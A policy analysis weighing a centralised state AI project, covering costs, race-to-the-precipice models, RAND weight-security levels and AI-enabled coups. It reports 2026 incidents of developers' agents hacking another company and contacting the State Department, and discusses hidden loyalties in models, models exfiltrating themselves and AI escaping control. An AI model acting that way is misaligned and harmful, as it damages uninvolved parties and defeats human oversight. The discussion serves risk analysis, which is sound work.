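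Several of these assumptions are now out of date. Berg and Ho expected American spending on AI hardware to average about $230 billion a year, but the four companies' capital spending alone is about three times that. Even though buildings and other equipment account for part of the difference, private developers may well reach the project's scale earlier than Epoch AI expected. If they do, a state budget of $244 billion would speed up AI development less than seemed likely in 2025.

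The end-of-2027 deadline has also become unrealistic. No such programme has begun, so three years of new state spending cannot fit before then. The government could meet the deadline only by quickly taking over a large share of the chips that companies already have or will soon receive.

Money would not remove every delay. Berg and Ho noted that developers need time for smaller trial runs before attempting a much larger model. A war over Taiwan could both give the government a reason to start a project and cut off its supply of chips. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft lowered its planned spending by $5 billion in October 2026 because outside suppliers had delivered data-centre capacity late. A state project would compete for the same equipment, and its orders could push prices up.

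### What €30–35 billion would buy in 2026

Juijn and colleagues chose 200,000 superchips because they thought a European developer would need about that many to match the leading private companies by 2026. In *Why EU's AI development needs a CERN moment*, Reddel and Pataki (2024) put the cost at €30–35 billion, about a third of the EU's seven-year research fund, and argued that no European company or country could afford enough chips on its own. Petropoulos and colleagues kept the same range in their 2025 blueprint and expected most of the money to come from the EU, member countries and private partners, with some income from licences and from renting out computing power.

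Industry spending has outgrown the estimate of €31.5 billion, which is about $38 billion at $1.20 to the euro. The four American companies spent that much every 17 days in the third quarter, while the same sum would have to fund the European project for three years.

The budget could still pay for a large model. Each GB200 contains two processors, each a little more than twice as fast as an H100, so the European project would have the equivalent of roughly 900,000 H100s, about a thirtieth of the pool in Berg and Ho's second method. A 100-day run on all the project's processors could perform almost 10<sup>28</sup> calculations, around 20 times as many as Grok 3 needed.

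A competitive developer also needs computing power for experiments, the next model and its customers. Juijn and colleagues would divide the chips among 3 to 10 research programmes, so no single model could use them all for long. They advise Europe not to try to beat American companies at their current methods, because those companies have better infrastructure and years of confidential knowledge. They would instead fund neglected approaches and look for one that made AI more trustworthy.

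In 2026, €30–35 billion would therefore buy a serious research institute and perhaps a useful model some way behind the frontier. It probably would not buy a lasting competitor to OpenAI unless one of the unusual approaches succeeded. The EU's investment plan includes €20 billion for gigafactories, according to the Center for Future Generations' *Strengthening AI trustworthiness*. That is about two-thirds of the proposed institution's cost, but it covers only computing sites.

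Juijn and colleagues also argue that if the research failed, Europe could recover most of its infrastructure investment by renting the chips to companies and universities. That would be easiest soon after the purchase, because chips lose value. In their own estimate, Berg and Ho assume that this loss is even over four years. At that rate, €13 billion of chips would be worth about €3 billion after the European project's first three years, although a shortage could keep rents higher.

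### Whether pooling saves money

People who want one central project often argue that rival developers waste money by duplicating work. The best evidence for this comes from Europe, where Juijn and colleagues describe a language-model programme in which 16 countries shared a budget of less than €100 million, too little to train a competitive general-purpose model. One adequately funded project would be more useful than 16 that could never grow large enough.

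Pooling computing power also helps a project that wants to train the largest possible model. Berg and Ho estimate that combining American computing power would give the biggest project four to five times what it would otherwise have. They think this alone would bring larger models about a year sooner.

But this speeds up development without reducing its cost. Suppose five developers each have $20 billion of chips. If they merge and use all the chips to train a much larger model, they have still spent $100 billion. They could save up to $80 billion by training only one model of the size each could have trained alone, but then they get no increase in scale. Supporters of a central project therefore cannot count the same chips as both a saving and a source of speed.

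The saving would be smaller in practice because customers would still need chips to run the finished models. Some duplication is also worth paying for when nobody knows which approach will work, as with Groves's several routes to bomb material and the parallel research programmes that Juijn and colleagues want.

Pooling therefore makes financial sense where each participant is too small to build a useful model alone. This is often the case for European governments, but much less so for the leading American developers, which can already pay for frontier training.

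### Whether public programmes overrun

According to the Congressional Research Service, officials originally expected to spend about $148 million on the Manhattan Project from 1942 to 1944. The final cost was almost 15 times as high, though it covered two more years. Secrecy made it almost impossible for Congress to control the project. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department what amounted to a blank cheque while knowing almost nothing about the project.

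Apollo's cost overrun is smaller when measured against the estimate that Congress received. NASA staff first projected $10 billion in 1961, then raised this to $13 billion. James Webb, who ran the agency, told Congress the programme would cost more than $20 billion, according to *Costs of Apollo and the Shuttle Program*, a web page that draws on Piers Bizony's book about him. The final $25.8 billion was more than two and a half times the first projection but only about 30% above $20 billion. Webb had added a large margin because he did not believe everything would work every time.

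The Planetary Society reports that most NASA programmes since Apollo missed their original schedules. It blames this largely on funding that came too late to solve difficult problems early, whereas Apollo's came when it was needed. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, estimates that Apollo cost $290 billion in 2025 dollars up to its first landing. Artemis, the current Moon programme, is on course to cost about $105 billion, but over a longer period. A government can spread the cost of a research project over more years if it accepts a later result, but a delay is hard to accept if the purpose is to win a race.

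A few famous projects show that first cost estimates for new technology can be badly wrong, but they are not enough to establish how often public programmes overrun or whether private ones do better. The Manhattan Project's 15-fold cost increase is probably a poor guide to the price of an AI data centre, because companies build many of them and chips have market prices. But nobody knows how many chips or training runs it would take to reach AGI.

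A government that promised to keep its programme at the frontier would also have to keep up with its competitors' spending. Between January and October 2026, the four companies' combined spending plans for the year rose from about $640 billion to at least $720 billion. A government that had budgeted from the January plans would have needed more money before the year ended, even if every building had come in on budget.

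The Congressional Research Service notes that the government itself was the customer for the atomic bomb and the Moon landings, whereas technology from federal energy research had to succeed in the market. The federal government created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to support large projects that industry considered too risky, but closed it in 1986, partly because energy prices had fallen. A general-purpose AI model would face a similar market risk, because the project could stay within its budget and still lose money if private companies sold something better.

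### Who bears the losses

Private investors currently carry most of the risk. In the first nine months of 2026, the four companies invested $496.7 billion, almost all of the $498 billion in cash their operations produced, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. A year earlier, their operating cash exceeded investment by $144 billion. Alphabet and Meta have stopped buying back shares.

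Borrowing is also growing. The four companies and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in those nine months, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Bank of America expects capital spending by the largest data-centre companies to reach as much as $1.16 trillion in 2027, which would leave them about $163 billion short of cash. If AI earns less than the companies hope, their shareholders will lose money first, and their lenders may lose money too.

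Government support can move some of these losses to taxpayers, but the amount depends on the form it takes:

| Arrangement | Who pays at the start | Who loses if AI earns too little | Who gains if it earns a lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment | Shareholders and lenders | Shareholders, then lenders | Shareholders |
| Loan guarantee | Shareholders and lenders | Shareholders, then taxpayers | Shareholders |
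| Promise to buy computing power | Shareholders and lenders | Taxpayers, up to the amount promised | Shareholders |
| Public data centres rented to developers | Taxpayers | Taxpayers, if rents fall | Developers, and taxpayers if rents rise |
| State-owned project | Taxpayers | Taxpayers | The public, if the state charges for the model |

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, briefly asked for a loan guarantee during the company's "backstop" controversy of November 2025. A guarantee appeals to a developer because it looks almost free at first. Suppose a government guarantee on a $100 billion loan lowers the interest rate from 7% to 5%, saving the developer $2 billion a year. If the developer has a 10% chance of defaulting and the lender would recover half the money, the government's expected loss is $5 billion. Taxpayers would owe $50 billion after a default, while the developer would keep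 the profit if the data centre succeeded.

Critics therefore had good reason to object to Friar's request, but not every state programme shifts private losses to the public. OpenAI received no guarantee, so its investors kept the risk. When a state funds work that companies would not pay for, such as shared safety tests, there is no private loss for it to take over. A government that hires a developer to build a model for public use may lose money, but it is paying for something it wants.

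The charge is strongest when the government pays for data centres that companies would have built anyway, or buys them after their value has fallen. In a slump, developers would have a strong incentive to describe their unused computing power as essential to national security. An independent valuation would help keep the price down, as would requiring shareholders and lenders to bear losses on past investments before the government spends any public money.

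Some of the burden would fall outside the federal budget. If a national project received the DX priority rating that the congressional commission proposed, other companies might wait longer for chips, and local utilities might wait longer for transformers. Households could pay more for electricity if the project took power faster than new plants replaced it. Berg and Ho expect these local effects to be small because they think other plants and regions could make up the difference.

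## Whether a central project makes AI development safer

A state programme might justify its cost by making a disaster less likely. People who want a centralised project, which would replace a country's competing frontier developers with one, often rely on this argument:

1. Competition makes developers cut their safety work.
2. A single project would end that competition.
3. It would protect its model weights better than companies can.
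4. It would use its lead over foreign rivals to make its models safe.
5. The public could trust the people in charge, or keep them in check.

Better protection of model weights would be useful even if competition continued. The claim about the people in charge matters more, because if it is false, a project that succeeded at everything else would give a very powerful technology to people who should not control it.

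### How a race affects safety work

Safety work takes researchers, compute and time that a developer could use to make its models more capable. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts that in 2024 several prominent safety researchers, including members of OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned from leading developers because they thought launch dates were taking precedence over safety. OpenAI says in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that it expects competitive pressure to grow as AI speeds up its own development.

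Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple mathematical model of this pressure in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

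Each team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Here e stands for the "enmity" between teams, which ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability, µ, determines how much a team gains by cutting corners. If µ is 1, dropping every precaution helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible capability to the highest. If µ is much larger, cutting corners matters less relative to capability.

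### One race worked through

Suppose µ is 1, e is 0.5, and every team knows how capable the others are. The leader has a capability of 0.9 and the runner-up 0.7.

If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, its score would be 0.3. The runner-up could beat that score with a safety level just under 0.4, for an expected payoff of almost 0.4. Its expected payoff from letting the leader win would be only 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5), so the runner-up would cut its precautions and the leader would have to do the same.

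This stops when the leader's safety level falls to 0.4. The runner-up could then win only with a level below 0.2, which would make winning worth less than 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.2 to the runner-up (0.4 × 0.5), so it has no reason to go lower. The leader therefore wins, and has a 60% chance of causing a disaster.

The leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity (e), up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 0.5, a lead of 0.5 would remove the risk, while a lead of 0.1 would make it 80%.

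Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know less. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all teams choose the same safety level, s. A team that cuts s by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth s × e. But with n teams, it would have won with probability 1/n anyway, so the extra risk lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss are equal at s = µ/(en), which is the level the teams choose. If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1). Both values of s are capped at 1.

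The table shows the average chance of disaster when µ is 1. The inputs are illustrative, so the percentages are useful for comparison but not as forecasts.

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a team that knows a rival is close behind. Fewer teams usually means less risk, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. If µ is 5 and e is 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against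 one.

### What a merger would change

In a model of an AI race, a team with no competitors would win however careful it was, so it would choose complete safety and the risk would fall to zero. This is the clearest theoretical argument for a centralised project. But it assumes that any team can make its AI completely safe by giving up some speed. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, a project without rivals could take every known precaution and still fail to control one.

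A merger would also leave some of the incentive to race in place. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides that incentive into three parts: impatience for the benefits, harm that falls on others, and the contest with competitors. Merging the developers would remove the contest between them, but the head of the merged project might still be impatient and would still bear only a tiny share of the harm from a global disaster.

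Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that teams within a single project could race each other for influence, and that competition between companies sometimes improves safety because they examine each other's models, publish safety research to look responsible, and try to sell products customers can rely on. OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic on outside evaluators is a small example. But customers notice an unreliable assistant much more easily than a model that might one day escape control, so competition probably does more to improve everyday reliability than to prevent disasters.

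Even without a race, having several projects creates more chances for something to go wrong. If five developers each had an independent 2% chance of losing control of a dangerous model, the chance of at least one losing control would be almost 10%. Rendall and colleagues describe a related problem, the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer determines the outcome for everyone. Merging the projects would help with this if the cautious people ended up in charge.

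Regulation could achieve some of the same results by binding every developer at once. Forethought considers this feasible but says that good rules are hard to write in such a new field. The first premise is therefore well supported, and the second holds within one country, though a merger isn't the only remedy there.

### From rival companies to rival states

An American project would not end competition from abroad. Rendall and colleagues cite a survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries in 2020. Most would have had little chance of winning, but China's leading developers would remain serious competitors.

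In the table, if everyone knows everyone's capability, merging five moderately hostile teams into two cuts the risk of disaster from 67% to 42%. But if the two remaining teams are states that each see the other's victory as being as bad as a disaster, the extra hostility raises the risk back to 67%. Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams so hostile that they would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

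Pooling American resources could make the race safer by giving the United States a larger lead. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race too, and Forethought thinks China might respond to a merger of American AI developers by merging its own. If China did this more efficiently than the United States, the American lead could shrink. Forethought is therefore unsure whether centralisation would make the race with China better or worse.

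Theorists disagree about whether fear of a disaster would restrain the two sides. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that it would not. Because both sides would suffer the disaster whoever caused it, the risk doesn't affect the choice between going first and going second, and each side races however terrible the disaster would be. By contrast, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* summarises a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high. Officials who believed the risk was high could therefore have a reason to slow down, unless they saw coming second as an even greater danger.

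Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. Armstrong and colleagues found ignorance safest, but in an older model where teams choose once and cannot make agreements. States that want to slow down together need to know whether the other side is keeping its promise, and Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can get in the way of trust. A secret state project would make an agreement to slow down harder to reach.

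*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out another assumption, that a disaster hurts every team equally. This fits a superintelligence that nobody can control, but not an accident that mostly harms the country where it happens. If the danger is that kind of accident, each state would have less to lose by letting the other go first, and the race would be less reckless than the table suggests.

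### Protecting the weights

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords and bribing staff to a military takeover. It defined five security levels (SL) by the attackers that each should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of the measures required |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and multifactor authentication |
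| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Few people with access, and only through software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the most capable states | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers of security |
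| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; eight independent layers of security |

RAND concluded in 2024 that security level 5 (SL5) was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough to stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a determined major power.

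Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, estimate that a developer could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private investment. They expect SL5 to take at least five years and to need active government support. Some of them work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers and could profit from their recommendations. They disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers check the paper for bias.

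A separate task force is more optimistic about the timetable and aims to make SL5 available to frontier developers by 2028 or 2029. It consulted security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The weights would be kept in sealed "enclaves", each inside a single building. A physical limit on outgoing data would protect the weights even if every other defence failed. With a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, for example, copying a 2-terabyte model over that connection would take 200 days.

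The limit would also make it difficult, perhaps impossible, to train one model across several sites, because developers would have to carry large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted drives. This is a problem for plans that spread a project's chips across several countries, like the European proposal for up to five linked campuses.

### What a state adds, and what a single target loses

A government can vet staff and guard sites, as Aschenbrenner proposed, and it can also catch foreign spies and share classified warnings about an attack. Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels of private vetting but are unsure whether any company could vet people well enough without government help. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that some checks might be illegal discrimination if a company ran them without a government order.

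Cost is another reason for the state to get involved. The strongest protection is expensive, and Gekker and colleagues argue that companies will buy too little of it because most of the benefit goes to the rest of society. A government could pay for it or require it.

Secrecy would make the work less pleasant and probably slower. American officials handle their most sensitive secrets in sealed, windowless rooms, which *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* compares to shipping containers. The rooms can get hot and stuffy, and staff often cannot bring in their phones or use ordinary office tools such as Slack or Zoom. The paper also warns that secrecy can keep facts and policies from being debated enough, which could be more dangerous than the discomfort.

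State secrecy is far from perfect. RAND lists several American intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite heavy investment in security. One example is the publication of a large collection of the CIA's hacking tools.

According to Forethought, merging a country's AI projects into one would give defenders fewer systems to protect and more money to protect each. But a rival would have a stronger reason to attack, and might do so earlier, before the defences were ready. A very large project could also have more staff and buildings to secure than the separate companies combined. Forethought expects a merger to help more against weaker thieves, such as criminals, than against China, which is capable of responding with a greater effort.

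Security also requires protecting the methods that improve AI systems, not just the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) looks at these methods, which exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads. A researcher can give some of them away in a short conversation, or by leaving a screen visible. A merged project would lose more from such a leak, because it would hold all the developers' best methods.

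The third premise is therefore about half right. Developers do need a state's help against the most capable spies, but the government could help several companies at once. Gekker and colleagues propose such a partnership. A merger would be necessary only if the government couldn't protect more than one project. Forethought sees no reason in principle why it couldn't, though it says it lacks expertise on this point.

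### When companies' own agents reached outside systems

Security measures mostly keep people out, but in 2026 developers also failed to contain their own AI agents. OpenAI's test models hacked another company, and Anthropic's agents sent visa applications to the State Department.

These cases are good evidence that containment at private companies is weak. Both companies have experienced safety teams, yet both let agents affect organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. It is less clear that competition was responsible. A company in a hurry may check its test environment less carefully, but a project without competitors could make the same engineering mistakes.

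The cases also don't show that a state would do better, because no government is known to have run comparable tests on frontier agents of its own. A state project would probably hire many of the same engineers and use the same methods. It might be more willing to accept slow, inconvenient work on an isolated network, where an agent couldn't reach outside websites. But a regulator could also require companies to run dangerous tests on such networks.

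Thiergart and colleagues treat an AI model that tries to copy itself out of a building as a kind of disloyal insider. They think much of the security that stops foreign spies would also stop the model. But their first draft contains no measures designed specifically for such models, so even the most demanding private standard is incomplete on this point.

OpenAI's disclosure allowed other developers, officials and the public to learn from its failure. A secret state project could classify a similar accident, especially if it embarrassed the government, and other countries might then repeat the mistake.

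### Whether a project would spend its lead on safety

The best use of a lead would be to slow down during the most dangerous period. Forethought places this between the first human-level AI and superintelligence, when safety research would be especially useful because researchers would have very capable systems to study. Good security would be essential, because theft of the model weights could quickly erase most of the lead.

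Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* adds that a larger lead would reduce the pressure to build dangerous military applications. But a project might not use its lead to slow down. If a government had justified the project by the need to beat China, its leaders would find it politically hard to announce a pause, even with a comfortable lead. They would also never be sure how far behind China was.

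The historical evidence is mixed. The Manhattan Project continued after the German threat had largely subsided. NASA stopped flying crews in the middle of its race with the Soviet Union, but only after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts. This shows that a state programme can stop when it has to, but the first disaster with a superintelligence might leave nobody able to redesign it.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes ways to make a pause more likely. A team separate from the managers would estimate the chance of a catastrophe at each checkpoint, and internal auditors would examine how the project handled its risks. Officials would also prepare for the possibility that the risk would prove unacceptable. These measures are sensible, but a risk estimate would not stop work by itself. The project would also need a risk limit above which work had to stop, set before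 competition intensified, and someone outside the project with the power to enforce it.

The congressional commission's proposal for a race to AGI contains no such rule. The fourth premise therefore relies on hope about how a future government would behave, and that government would be under great pressure to continue.

### How a few people could seize power

If a centralised project succeeded, it would create another danger. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, consider AI systems that are better than the best human experts at skills such as strategy, weapons development and hacking. The paper points out that even a dictator relies on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse an order. If AI systems did their jobs, a small group might no longer need their cooperation to rule.

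Summarising the argument, Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* describes three main risks:

- A leader could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to that leader alone.
- Someone could train hidden loyalties into a model, so that it appeared to serve everyone but secretly worked for them.
- A few people could keep the most powerful systems to themselves.

The people most likely to plot to seize power are the heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, so the danger exists with private developers too. One company could get far ahead of the others, or its head could conspire with a president. Established democracies would also be at risk.

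A single project would make all of this easier. With no competitor close behind, it could stop selling its best systems without losing customers. Fewer independent experts would be able to find a hidden loyalty, and there would be less reason to expose a rival's misconduct. Forethought expects any AGI developer to work closely with the state, but a president can supervise one project much more closely than five.

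Governments already have sole authority over the armed forces, intelligence and police. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* argues that the checks on these powers are weak and that AI could weaken them further. Companies often cannot see what officials do with their models, sometimes because the contract forbids them from keeping any data. As AI replaces officials, fewer people will be left to refuse or delay an illegal order.

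### Safeguards and how they could fail

Researchers have proposed many ways to control the people in charge. The table lists the main ones.

| Safeguard | What it would do | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Split control | Require several people or institutions to approve sensitive uses of a model | One leader might be able to appoint or dismiss all of them |
| Legislative oversight | Let elected representatives examine the project and limit its powers | They may lack access, technical staff or the will to challenge their own party |
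| Outside audit | Let independent experts search models for secret loyalties | They might miss a well-hidden loyalty, or the project might restrict their access |
| Shared access | Give other institutions and companies models nearly as good as the project's own | The project could withdraw access, and more copies would make theft easier |
| Several suppliers | Have the government buy AI for critical systems from independent developers | A centralised project would leave no other domestic frontier developer to buy from |

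Thiergart and colleagues would require two people to approve critical operations on the most dangerous models. This works well against a lone thief but less well against a president who chooses both approvers. To guard against that, the approvals would have to come from institutions that answer to different people, such as Congress and the courts. These institutions would also have to act quickly enough not to paralyse the project, which they rarely do.

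Congress had almost no control over the Manhattan Project because of its secrecy. Legislators could oversee a central AI project better if they had their own access to the models and employed technical staff with security clearances. But the project's managers would still know far more than the legislators, and could argue that any delay legislators demanded would help China.

Outside audits have a technical weakness as well as a political one, because nobody has a reliable way to prove that a model contains no secret loyalty. Auditors can test a model in thousands of situations, but someone clever enough to hide a loyalty would make it appear only in a situation the auditors were unlikely to try. Auditors would also need to inspect the training data and the record of who changed the model. The evaluators that companies let in during 2026 have not yet received all the access they were promised,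 and a classified project could refuse access more easily.

Davidson and colleagues recommend shared access and several suppliers because both leave some power outside the project. Both safeguards are hard to combine with centralisation. A central project could let many companies adapt and sell its models, but its leaders could later change that policy. Forethought points out that competing companies have to sell good models to survive, so competition is a more durable protection than such a policy.

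Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising AI development would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. It calls its analysis a rough research note, and it is much less confident in this conclusion than in its view that nobody should be sure either way. It might change its mind if regulating competing companies proved hopeless, if only a single project could be made secure, or if somebody designed convincing checks on a central project's leaders.

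The answer also depends heavily on how likely AI is to escape human control without a merger. Suppose a merger would reduce that risk by a fifth but raise the chance of a dictatorship by three percentage points. For someone who puts the risk of losing control at 10%, the merger would remove two points of risk and add three. Someone who puts it at 40% could reasonably support the merger, because it would remove eight points and add three. Forethought's researchers put the risk below 10%, and they acknowledge that people who think it is higher may disagree.

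Governments could also adopt only part of a centralised project. Forethought suggests a central body whose approval is required to train any much more capable model, while companies continue to compete on models that don't need approval. It also suggests a central project that only trains and tests the basic model, then has to share a nearly equal version with several companies to develop and sell. The approval body would be easier to undo if it went wrong, because the independent companies would still exist.
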